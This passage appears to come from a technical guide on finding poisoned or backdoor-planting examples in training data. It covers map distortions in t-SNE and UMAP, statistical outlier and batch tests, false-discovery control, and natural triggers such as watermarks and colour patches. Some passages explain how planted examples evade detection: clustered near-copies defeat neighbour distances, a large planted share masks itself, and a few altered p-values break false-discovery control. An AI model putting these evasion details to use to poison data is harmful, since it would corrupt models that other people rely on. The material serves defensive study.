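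However, a map without a gap is weak evidence that the data is clean. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) maps 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia. The first two components captured 6.6% of the variance, compared with 49% for a set of mouse brain cells, and the Wikipedia map was a fuzzy cloud. A small planted group is unlikely to show up in the top two directions of a varied text collection. Le and colleagues similarly needed many directions to deal with rare poison in program code.

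### How t-SNE places the dots

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) tries to draw each example near its nearest neighbours and largely ignores longer distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the calculation. For each example $x_i$, the algorithm converts distances into the probability that another example $x_j$ is its neighbour:

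$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\big(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ determines how far the neighbourhood of $x_i$ reaches. The user controls it through the *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of neighbours each example should have. The algorithm adjusts $\sigma_i$ until $2^{H_i}$ equals the chosen perplexity, where $H_i$ is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. For example, thirty neighbours with a probability of 1/30 each give a perplexity of 30, which is a common default.

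Next, the algorithm gives each pair a single value, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. The dots $y_i$ on the plane get pair values too, from a curve that falls more slowly with distance:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

Starting from an initial layout, the algorithm moves the dots in small steps to reduce the loss

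$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Neighbours drawn far apart have a large $p_{ij}$ and a small $q_{ij}$, which makes the loss high. Pairs that are not neighbours have a $p_{ij}$ near zero, so they add almost nothing to the loss directly. Only the shared denominator of $q_{ij}$ pushes them apart.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) also links each example to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and then arranges the dots so that linked ones lie close together. According to de Bodt and colleagues, it pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE, which makes its clusters more compact. *Reviewer #2* (2025), a conference poster, attributes the main difference between the methods to how UMAP places the dots rather than how it models neighbours. A tighter cluster on a UMAP map therefore doesn't mean that the group is more distinct.

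### Why sizes and gaps carry little meaning

t-SNE largely removes differences in density because it gives every example its own width $\sigma_i$. If two clusters are identical except that one is a hundred times as spread out, and both are far from everything else, the widths in the larger cluster will be a hundred times as large. The probabilities will then be the same in both clusters, so they give no basis for drawing the clusters at different sizes. As a result, 200 near-copies of one text can cover as much of the map as 200 loosely related texts, although the near-copies should interest a reviewer more.

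The gaps between clusters are just as unreliable. The exponential in the first formula is about $2\times10^{-22}$ for an example ten widths away and about $10^{-87}$ for one twenty widths away. Both values are effectively zero in the loss, so the two distances have almost the same effect on it.

A two-dimensional map also cannot always preserve the distances between clusters. In *Cluster and then Embed*, Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) generated ten clusters that were all equally far apart, an arrangement that is impossible in two dimensions. t-SNE drew some of them in a ring around the others, so some pairs looked close and others distant. Coda and colleagues suggest clustering the data in the original space first and then drawing each cluster separately.

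### What a clear cluster on a t-SNE map proves

Earlier theorems had shown that t-SNE separates clusters that are far enough apart in the data. Bergam and colleagues asked whether clear clusters on the map also imply clear clusters in the data. They measured separation by the average silhouette score $\bar{S}$, which Chen and colleagues also used and which is higher for more distinct clusters. For any dataset $X$ divided into clusters of at least two points, and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, they proved that another dataset $X_\varepsilon$ exists with

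$$\bar{S}(X_\varepsilon) = \varepsilon\,\bar{S}(X), \qquad \text{t-SNE}(X_\varepsilon) = \text{t-SNE}(X)$$

Here $\text{t-SNE}(X)$ is the set of all layouts the algorithm could converge to, and the equality holds at every perplexity. Strongly separated clusters and barely separated clusters can produce the same map.

The proof adds the same constant $C$ to every squared distance. This multiplies the numerator of $p_{j|i}$ and every term in its denominator by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. Suppose that examples are 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters, which gives a silhouette score of $(3-1)/3 = 0.67$. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances makes the distances 31.64 and 31.76 and lowers the score to 0.004, but t-SNE draws the same map.

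A group with a low silhouette score can still be distinct, though. For example, suppose two groups of vectors have 2,000 coordinates, a variance of 1 in every direction, and means 10 apart. Typical distances are 63.2 within a group and 64.0 between groups, so the silhouette score is only about 0.01. Yet along the line between the means, fewer than one example in a million lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring a shared constant may help t-SNE filter out this kind of noise, but their theorem means that a reviewer can't judge from the map how distinct a group is.

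They also proved that tiny changes in the data can produce completely different maps. For any two maps that t-SNE can produce with the same number of points, there are two datasets that produce them and whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. With 200 points and differences of about 1%, they obtained very different maps.

Another of their theorems limits how far t-SNE can draw one dot from the rest. In a large dataset, the empty margin between an outlier and the other dots can't exceed about 3.3 times the diameter of the others (or 3.3 units, if that diameter is below 1), however remote the example really is. In practice the margin was rarely above 0.2. The margin is limited because the probabilities $p_{j|i}$ add up to 1 for every example, so even the most isolated one gets a full set of neighbours, and the algorithm pulls its dot towards theirs.

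Bergam and colleagues illustrate these failures with three maps. Each would cause a different mistake in a search for poison.

| Data | t-SNE map | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal distances between all points | Two clear clusters | The team investigates a group that barely exists |
| Two clear clusters and one added point | One shapeless blob | A planted group stays hidden |
| Clusters plus outliers that make up a third of the data | Two clear clusters | Scattered planted examples look ordinary |

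The blob appeared because the added point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and t-SNE gathered the dots around it. In a similar experiment with 400 points, a principal-component map of the same data still showed both clusters. A single added point affected UMAP less, but several could change the shape of its clusters. A reviewer can check for this by counting how often each example appears among the nearest neighbours of others, then redrawing the map without the examples that appear unusually often.

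t-SNE can hide outliers in real data. Bergam and colleagues mapped 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. The principal-component map kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. Small planted groups could disappear in the same way. If ten planted examples are close only to one another and the perplexity is 30, t-SNE has to find most of their neighbours among the clean examples.

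### How far analysts can trust these plots

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) review earlier tests and rate t-SNE and UMAP above principal components for finding both clusters and outliers, citing a user study for each task. Their rating for outliers disagrees with the theorem, which may be partly because the definitions differ. Jeon and colleagues count points whose membership in a cluster is doubtful as outliers, whereas the outliers in the theorem lie far from all other points. A reviewer looking for poison could meet either kind, so they should draw both a principal components map and a t-SNE or UMAP map.

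There is no such disagreement about distances. Jeon and colleagues examined 136 papers on visual analysis and found that many used t-SNE or UMAP to judge how far apart clusters were, though they consider neither method suitable for this. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Three of the 12 researchers they interviewed used UMAP because they feared that peer reviewers would criticise anything else. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also found that analysts commonly read meaning into distances that their maps did not preserve.

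Both methods involve chance, so redrawing a map can show which features change from run to run, but a feature that stays the same may still be false. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, tested redrawing by running UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. On some datasets, the number of visible clusters and outliers changed between runs. But when the data were a featureless three-dimensional cloud of random points, the maps hardly changed, and all had the same false patches of high and low density. UMAP was fitting chance variations in that sample, which were the same in every run.

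Their remedy is to add noise to the data or leave out some examples before each run. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patterns with little effect on map quality. Heavier noise and subsampling preserved local detail less well, which matters here because a small planted group is local detail. In a random tenth of the data, only about five of 50 planted examples would remain.

van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, check the neighbour links before the algorithm draws anything. They call their measures precision and recall, but these describe the links between examples and not the performance of a detector. If $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between examples $i$ and $j$, and $\ell_i$ is the label of $i$, precision is

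$$P(i) = \frac{\sum_{j:\,\ell_j=\ell_i} w_{ij}}{\sum_{j} w_{ij}}$$

or the share of an example's link strength that goes to examples with its own label. Recall measures how well examples with the same label are connected. In its lenient version, it equals 1 if a chain of links within the label reaches every member. The strict version requires a direct link to each one.

One test used three well-separated clusters of 50 points. At a perplexity of 2, precision was perfect but recall was very low, and t-SNE broke each cluster into many small pieces. A reviewer could have mistaken the pieces for a dozen or more suspicious groups. At a perplexity of 68, precision and recall were both perfect and the map showed three clusters. At a perplexity of 149, precision was 0.37, so most of the link strength joined points from different clusters.

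The measures can also reveal errors in the map. On a set of 19,029 brain fibres, UMAP split one class in two on one run but not on another with the same settings. Recall for that class was high in both runs, so its members were connected and the split was an artefact. The method needs labels, which web text usually lacks, but a reviewer can label the members of a suspected island as one class and everything else as another.

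### The case for maps

Maps can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. De Bodt and colleagues list examples from earlier work, including clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, duplicated samples, incorrect labels, and differences caused by how laboratories processed their batches. In their own comparison of six mapping methods on four datasets, t-SNE best preserved each example's ten nearest neighbours, the property a reviewer needs to find a tight group. Modern versions of t-SNE can handle tens of millions of examples.

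Several of the 21 co-authors develop such methods, and one is a creator of UMAP, so they have some stake in the question. They still recommend using a map to form a hypothesis and then testing it by other means. They also warn against running a clustering algorithm on the two-dimensional coordinates, because the algorithm will pick up the map's distortions too.

### Checking an island

The following routine combines their advice with the tests above.

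1. Redraw the map with several random seeds and neighbourhood sizes, leaving out a random 10% of the examples each time. Fix the number of maps in advance and keep them all, to avoid choosing the most striking one.
2. Compare the island with a linear projection. Look beyond the first two components, and also compute the line from the mean of the island to the mean of the rest. Use half of the examples to find this line and the other half to see whether there is a gap along it.
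3. In the original space, find the nearest neighbours of each member and count how many belong to the island. Check the distances as well, because adding a constant to the squared distances leaves the order of the neighbours unchanged.
4. Map a clean dataset of the same size and type with the same settings, and apply the same checks to its islands.
5. Colour the dots by source, date and length before drawing any conclusion.

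The reviewer needs the clean map as a comparison because they chose the island for looking separate. The points in such an island tend to be one another's neighbours even in random data, so comparing the count with pure chance is too lenient a test.

As an invented example, suppose a team maps 20,000 customer-service transcripts and sees two islands, one of 150 transcripts and one of 200.

| Check | Island of 150 | Island of 200 |
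|---|---|---|
| Maps in which the members stay together | 6 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Gap along the line between the means | None | Clear |
| Share of the 15 nearest neighbours inside the island | 24% | 96% |
| Source and date | Mixed | One contractor, one week |
| Length | Mixed | Mixed |

The island of 150 transcripts is no more distinct than the islands in trusted data. It contains 24% of its transcripts' neighbours, compared with the 0.75% expected by chance. When the team maps 20,000 trusted transcripts, it finds five islands of similar size, four of which have shares between 15% and 35%. The island of 150 also splits up in most of the maps, and there is no gap along the line. The team stops treating it as a group, though each of its transcripts still goes through the other checks.

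The island of 200 passes every test of whether it is a real group. However, the fifth island on the clean map has a share of 94% and contains copies of a shop's holiday notice, so harmless text can be just as compact. The team reads the 200 transcripts and finds that they all end with the same odd sentence, which could be a trigger or the contractor's standard sign-off.

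## Statistical checks across batches and how many false alarms they raise

In the example of the 200 transcripts, one contractor had supplied the whole isolated cluster in a single week. Simple statistics can measure how unlikely that would be by chance, and how far an example or a batch lies from data the team already trusts. These checks need only the embeddings, so a team can run them on every delivery without retraining a model. But running them thousands of times will also raise many false alarms.

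### Distance from the centre

An example ten units from the average is unusual if clean data varies by one unit in that direction, and ordinary if it varies by ten. The *Mahalanobis distance* accounts for this by scaling the distance from the centre by the covariance:

$$M(x) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here $z$ is the embedding of $x$, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the reference examples. For labelled data, *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a version with one mean per class and a shared covariance, which scores an example by its distance to the nearest class mean. A reviewer looking for poison should use the mean of the example's labelled class instead. A stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" may lie close to the other stop signs, in which case the nearest-class version would give it a low score.

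A small shift in one direction is hard to detect from total distance when embeddings have many coordinates. If clean embeddings have 500 coordinates and follow a standard normal distribution, their squared distances from the mean average 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. A trigger that moves an example by five standard deviations in one direction adds only about 25 to its squared distance, which is within the normal variation, although the shift would be obvious if measured along that direction alone.

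A large planted group can also hide itself by changing the mean and covariance, an effect that *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019) calls masking. Suppose a team computes $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the suspect data, and a share $\varepsilon$ of it is planted. The group pulls the mean towards itself and adds variance in its own direction, so the scaled distance from the centre to the group's mean can never exceed

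$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}$$

however far away the group really is. The limit is 4.4 when 5% of the data is planted and 2 when 20% is. Computing the mean and covariance from trusted data avoids the problem, and so do robust estimates like those in SPECTRE.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The other common score is the $k$-th-neighbour distance from which local outlier scores are built, measured here to examples in a reference set:

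$$r_k(x) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|$$

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) first scales every embedding to length 1. Its method assumes nothing about how the data are distributed, whereas the Mahalanobis distance works best when each class is roughly normally distributed. In the paper's network, the embeddings of each class failed a test of normality.

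They compared the two scores on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using images from other collections as the outliers. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the neighbour distance missed 29% of the outliers on average and the Mahalanobis distance missed 38%. But the better score depended on the type of outlier. The Mahalanobis distance missed fewer of the house-number images (9%, compared with 28% for the neighbour distance) but more of the photographs of places (84%, compared with 48%). None of these images was poisoned, so the results are weak evidence of how many planted examples either score would catch.

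Neighbour distances can fail when planted examples are nearly identical. If 40 near-copies sit close together and $k$ is 10, each copy's ten nearest neighbours are other copies, so $r_k$ is close to zero. The planted examples then appear more normal than almost anything else. *Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data* (2019) describes this failure in an algorithm that relies on nearest-neighbour distances. *Outlyingness Scores with Cluster Catch Digraphs* (2025) gives an example with only four outliers close together, two of which got scores similar to regular points. Goldblum and colleagues cite poisoning attacks that exploited the same weakness.

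A local outlier score has the same weakness. Setting $k$ above the size of the group of planted examples helps, but the team doesn't know that size. Searching for neighbours only in trusted data is safer, because the planted examples have no copies there. This works only if the encoder represents the trigger, and an encoder trained on other data may not.

### Comparing a new batch with trusted data

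Both scores judge examples one at a time. A *two-sample test* asks instead whether two whole sets, such as a new batch and trusted earlier data, could come from the same distribution. Stone (2026), in *PTED*, bases one on the energy distance:

$$D^2(F,G) = 2\,\bar d_{FG} - \bar d_{FF} - \bar d_{GG}$$

Here $F$ is the distribution of the new batch, $G$ is that of the trusted data, and each $\bar d$ is the average distance between two random examples drawn from the distributions in its subscript. The formula subtracts the average distance within each distribution from twice the average distance between them. The result is zero only if $F$ and $G$ are the same.

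The number has no natural scale, so the test compares it with what chance would produce. It pools the two sets, shuffles the labels "new" and "trusted" at random, and computes the distance again. After $N$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one}}{N+1}$$

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. If the two sets are random draws from the same distribution, a test at the 1% level raises a false alarm at most 1% of the time, whatever that distribution is.

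It is much less good at finding a little poison in a large batch. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the new batch comes from a planted distribution $W$ and the rest matches the trusted distribution $G$, the formula reduces to

$$D^2(F,G) = \varepsilon^2 D^2(W,G)$$

With 30 planted examples in a batch of 2,000, the squared distance is about 1/4,400 of what it would be if the whole batch were planted. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, found the same difficulty across several tests and many kinds of altered image. When 10% of the new images were altered, their best method detected the change 54% of the time with 1,000 new images and 66% with 10,000. They suggest outlier detection for such cases.

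The tests also detect harmless differences. Rabanser and colleagues found that the standard training and test sets of MNIST digits, supposedly a random split, differ significantly. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$. The difference did not harm the classifier. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that two-sample tests can also give different results in different embedding spaces.

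A significant result doesn't identify the examples responsible. To find them, Rabanser and colleagues train a classifier to tell old data from new, using half of each set for training and the other half for testing. If the classifier beats chance, the reviewer can read the examples it most confidently labels as new. The classifier performed poorly with 100 or fewer new examples but improved with more.

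### Is a cluster concentrated in one batch?

Once a team has found a cluster, it can ask where the members came from. Suppose a collection of 100,000 examples arrived in 50 batches of 2,000, and a clustering algorithm finds a compact group of 40. If the group has nothing to do with the batches, each batch should contribute

$$E = \frac{40 \times 2{,}000}{100{,}000} = 0.8$$

examples on average. In fact, 30 of the 40 came from batch 17.

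Let $N$ be the size of the collection, $n$ the size of the batch and $m$ the size of the cluster. The probability that at least $x$ members come from that batch by chance is

$$P(X \ge x) = \sum_{i=x}^{m} \frac{\binom{n}{i}\binom{N-n}{m-i}}{\binom{N}{m}}$$

For $x = 30$ this probability is less than 1 in $10^{42}$. Even four members from one batch would have a probability of only about 0.8%, which is significant at the 1% level.

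The same formula works for contributors, annotation tools or weeks, if $n$ is the number of examples from each one. A contractor who wrote 60% of the collection should account for about 24 of the 40 members, so finding 25 is not suspicious.

Chance can't explain the 30 examples, so they very probably share a source or a process. This doesn't show that anyone intended harm, because batch 17 might contain a company's standard disclaimer, the output of a faulty scraper, or the only legal contracts in the collection. In the last case, every cluster of contracts would be concentrated there, so the team should compute the expected count from batches of the same type. The formula is also valid only if each member landed in its batch independently. If a crawler saved one page 30 times, the copies are closer to one event than to 30, and the tiny probability overstates the evidence.

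To test all the batches at once, a team can use Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which Rabanser and colleagues apply to class counts in old and new data. For one cluster it is

$$X^2 = \sum_{b=1}^{50} \frac{(O_b - 0.8)^2}{0.8}$$

where $O_b$ is the number of members from batch $b$. Chance gives about 49. If the ten members from outside batch 17 all come from different batches, the statistic is about 1,100. The usual chi-squared tables are unreliable when the expected counts are this small, so the team should shuffle the batch labels to get a p-value.

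### A pattern in every batch

Suppose that the 40 members come from 40 different batches. No batch has more than one, so the concentration test flags nothing. $X^2$ is 10, which is too low to be likely by chance, because a random scatter would put 40 examples into 40 different batches only about once in ten billion tries. A check for suspiciously even spread would therefore catch this arrangement. But if the planted examples fall into batches at random, their counts look like those of a harmless topic that appears everywhere, and no comparison between batches can distinguish them.

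A useful check compares the suspect data with data from outside the collection. The team can find the cluster in one half of the suspect data, then count how many examples fall in the same region in the other half and in 50,000 trusted earlier examples. A count in the first half would be biased because the team picked the region for being crowded there. If the second half has 20 such examples and the trusted data has none, the chance of a result this lopsided, assuming equal rates, is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million.

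Counting the examples in one cluster is far more sensitive here than running a two-sample test on all the data, because the planted share is 0.04%, which would shrink the energy distance by a factor of about six million. The trusted data must predate the poison, or the pattern will be in both sets. A new but harmless pattern, such as a redesigned cookie notice, would give the same result as a planted one.

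### Why most flagged examples are clean

A check on single examples with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would be strong by the standards of published experiments. Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 examples, of which 250 are poisoned, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The check would find about 237 of the poisoned examples, but it would also flag 1% of the 999,750 clean ones, or about 9,998. About 2.3% of the 10,235 flagged examples would be poisoned.

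In general, with poisoning rate $\rho$, recall $R$ and false-positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\rho R}{\rho R + (1-\rho) f}$$

When $\rho$ is this small, precision depends mostly on $f$.

| False-positive rate | Flagged examples | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,235 | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 1,237 | 19% |
| 0.01% | 337 | 70% |

Raising recall from 95% to 100% in the first row would add about 12 poisoned examples and leave precision at 2.4%.

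Reading 10,235 flagged examples at one minute each takes about 170 hours. A team can reduce this by clustering the examples first and reading a sample from each group. Suppose there are 200 groups, averaging about 50 examples each, and one group of 250 contains most of the poison. Reading ten examples from each group takes about 33 hours. Precision counted by group is even lower than before, because only one group in 200 is malicious, but the team makes 200 decisions instead of 10,235. Each decision is also better informed, because a repeated phrase is easier to notice across ten texts than in one.

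How much grouping reduces the reading depends on how pure the groups are. A reviewer who reads ten random examples from a group will miss the poison about once in a thousand times if half the group is poisoned, but 35% of the time if only a tenth is. Flagged examples that fit no group still need separate treatment, and an attack that uses varied wording could leave most of its examples ungrouped.

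### Thousands of tests at once

Testing clusters also raises false alarms. Testing 500 clusters against each of 50 batches takes 25,000 tests. At the 1% level, about 250 of them will be significant by chance even if no cluster is concentrated in any batch.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here it requires a p-value below $0.01/25{,}000 = 4\times10^{-7}$, which limits the chance of even one false alarm to 1%. The 30 examples from batch 17 easily meet this threshold, but weaker patterns do not.

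A review team can usually tolerate some false alarms if most of its leads are real. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false alarms among the results that a procedure flags. Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, set out the standard way to control it:

1. Sort the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(N)}$.
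2. Choose the acceptable rate $q$, and find the largest $i$ for which $p_{(i)} \le iq/N$.
3. Flag the tests with the $i$ smallest p-values.

With ten tests and $q = 10\%$, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.027 and 0.055 and the rest are above 0.2, the procedure flags three tests. Bonferroni at the 10% level would flag only the first.

The guarantee requires independent p-values or certain kinds of positive dependence. Tests of one cluster against 50 batches don't meet this requirement, because 30 members in one batch leave fewer for the others. It is better to test each cluster once, by recording the largest number of members from any batch and shuffling the batch labels to see how often chance produces a number that large. The resulting 500 tests give about five false alarms at the 1% level. Flagging even one cluster at $q = 10\%$ requires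 a p-value of 0.0002 or less, and therefore at least 4,999 shuffles.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) explains that the false discovery rate is also an average over the randomness in the data, so the share of false alarms in one collection can be higher. An adversary can raise that share further. Chen and his co-authors show that, under some conditions, changing a few p-values, or even one, can break control of the false discovery rate. The risk is greatest when the procedure would otherwise flag few tests, as when a team is looking for rare poison.

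Correcting for multiple tests removes only alarms due to chance. A cluster of disclaimers from one contractor really is concentrated in that contractor's batches, so it counts as a true discovery and stays flagged after any correction. A collection from many suppliers may contain hundreds of such harmless clusters.

### Outlier scores with a guaranteed error rate

Neighbour and Mahalanobis distances are not probabilities, so they can't go straight into these corrections. *Conformal p-values* convert any outlier score $s$ into a p-value by comparing an example with $n$ trusted ones. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study them in detail. If higher scores are more unusual, the p-value is

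$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of trusted examples with a score of at least } s(x)}{n+1}$$

An example that scores higher than all but four of 999 trusted examples gets a p-value of 0.005. The p-values depend on each other because they are all computed from the same trusted set, but Bates and colleagues prove that the false-discovery procedure remains valid under this kind of dependence.

Finding rare poison this way takes a lot of trusted data. To flag 250 poisoned examples in 1,000,000 at $q = 10\%$, their p-values must be around $250 \times 0.1/1{,}000{,}000 = 0.000025$. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so the team needs about 40,000 trusted examples, and the poisoned examples must score higher than every trusted one. On average, about 25 clean examples would also score that high, which fits the 10% target, but the number varies widely with the choice of trusted set. About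 one team in seven would get more than 50, and at least a sixth of its flagged examples would be clean. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of trusted sets, such as 95%, but these detect fewer outliers.

Combining evidence across a batch is riskier because Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values into one test, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three times as many new examples as trusted ones, a test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm on clean data 20.5% of the time.

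The guarantees rest on three assumptions that training data can easily violate:

- The clean part of the new data must come from the same distribution as the trusted data. A new language or a new camera breaks this without any attack.
- The scoring model must not have trained on the new examples unless it treats the trusted ones the same way. This is awkward, because a model trained on the suspect data is often the one whose embeddings show the trigger.
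- The trusted set must be clean.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) tested the last assumption, that the trusted set is clean. Ordinary outliers in it made the method too cautious. On six image datasets with a target false-positive rate of 1%, contamination of 5% lowered the actual rate to 0.4%, and the method would have found almost twice as many outliers with a perfectly clean set. This would help an attacker who had already got the same poison into the trusted set. Contaminating examples with unusually low scores can instead raise the number of false alarms.

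### Setting a threshold and losing valid examples

A threshold based on trusted data doesn't require the poisoning rate, which many poison detectors need and a review team rarely knows. Sun and colleagues set the threshold at the distance that 95% of ordinary examples stay within, and *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the same rule with a user-chosen false-positive rate. A team that can read 2,000 examples out of 1,000,000 might set the rate at 0.2%. Bates and colleagues provide an upper bound on the false-positive rate that holds at every threshold simultaneously, so a team can look at the scores before choosing a threshold.

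This fixes the number of false alarms but not the recall, which depends on a trigger that nobody has seen. A team also can't infer the poisoning rate from the number of extra examples the check flags. In the collection with 250 poisoned examples, the check flagged 10,235, compared with about 10,000 expected in a clean collection. If the team had measured the 1% false alarm rate on 100,000 trusted examples, its estimate of the number of false alarms would be uncertain by about 315 per million examples, which is more than the excess of about 235.

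When in doubt, a team might delete everything above the threshold. Bashari and colleagues tested the effect of this on the trusted set itself. They removed as many of the highest-scoring examples as there were true outliers, then used the rest as the reference. The target false-positive rate was again 1%.

| Outliers in the trusted set | Actual rate, nothing removed | Actual rate, top scores removed | Actual rate, only confirmed outliers removed |
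|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

Some of the removed examples were valid but unusual. Without them, the reference set covered too narrow a range of normal data, so the method flagged more valid examples. A team that deletes what it flags and trusts the rest would repeat this error with every delivery. The last column gives the results when people labelled the 50 highest-scoring examples and removed only the true outliers. This kept the false-positive rate at or below its target and, with 5% contamination, found 79% more outliers than leaving the reference set unchanged.

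These figures are averages, so they don't show which kinds of valid example were lost. In other experiments, most of the false alarms that Gao and colleagues examined were images that their network had misclassified, and many of the pairs that Huang and colleagues discarded were useless for training. Neither result rules out heavy losses in a small group. Suppose texts in a rare dialect make up 5,000 of 1,000,000 examples, and a check flags 40% of them but only 0.8% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is still about 1%, but deleting the flagged examples would remove 2,000 of the dialect texts. A team can check for this before deleting anything by measuring the false-positive rate in trusted data separately for each language, source and topic.

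## What real datasets contain: harmless patterns and known cases of poisoning

Poisoned data is rare, so review teams spend most of their time on patterns that nobody planted. Some are just untidy data, while others change a model's behaviour as much as a planted trigger would. Researchers have found both kinds in widely used public datasets.

### A source tag on photographs of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both classifiers were accurate on horses. For each decision, the researchers traced the classifier's output back through the model to produce a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed. The neural network's decisions depended mostly on the horse and rider, while those of the Fisher vector classifier,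 an older kind of model, depended mostly on the lower left corner of the picture, which contained a small tag with the photograph's source.

About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, which was distinctive of that class. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the dataset's creators had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, where pictures of horses very often carried a copyright watermark.

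When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse image, the Fisher vector classifier became much less likely to recognise the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". The tag therefore worked as a trigger, although nobody had planted it. Removing it barely affected the output of the neural network, which had been pretrained on other images. A reviewer who tested only that network would have concluded that the tag was harmless.

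Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the researchers also clustered them. The horse heatmaps fell into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in upright photographs, and tags in wide ones. Clustering also showed that the neural network was using a shortcut. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that made each picture square, which was mostly plain blue around aeroplanes. The researchers had already checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. The original image files contained no padding, so inspecting them would not have revealed the shortcut either.

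### Coloured patches beside harmless skin lesions

The skin-cancer images of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) contain a much stronger pattern. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found coloured patches, which are charts for calibrating colour, in 8,973 of 19,298 images of benign lesions and in none of 2,506 images of malignant ones. Every image with a patch in this collection is therefore benign, compared with about 80% of those without one.

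Earlier researchers had noticed the patches. Nauta and colleagues measured how the patches affected a classifier by editing test images. They used an image-generating model to paint skin over the patches in benign images, and they pasted patches into malignant images without covering the lesion. They then painted over the patches in the training data, retrained the classifier, and repeated both tests.

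| Images that the classifier labelled correctly | Original training data | Patches painted over in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, unedited | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch added | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| Benign with patch, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign with patch, patch removed | 78.8% | 99.3% |

Adding a patch made the original classifier miss most of the cancers it had previously caught. Nauta and colleagues report that the patch reversed 69.5% of correct diagnoses, but the figures in the table imply that this is a share of all malignant images. The share of correct diagnoses reversed would be about 78%.

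The retrained classifier still did much worse when a patch appeared beside a malignant lesion, although its training data no longer contained visible patches. Painting skin over the same area did not have this effect, so the patch was not just hiding useful information. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the classifier was unreliable on patches because it had never seen one. A pattern can therefore change a model's answers even if the model learned nothing from it in training, and reviewers need to allow for this when they add a suspicious pattern to test images.

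*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) notes that the patched images are also consistently at a lower scale than the others, which may make them easier to classify even when a model ignores the patch. If their embeddings formed a cluster, the patch might be only part of the reason.

### Triggers in models that nobody attacked

The tag and the patches are visible in the training data. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, instead searched finished models for natural backdoors. They downloaded 56 models that their developers had trained in the ordinary way, and looked for a single change that would make a model give a chosen wrong answer on most inputs. In simplified form, the search solves

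$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,L\big(F(T_\theta(x)),\,t\big) + \lambda\,R\big(T_\theta(x),\,x\big)\big]$$

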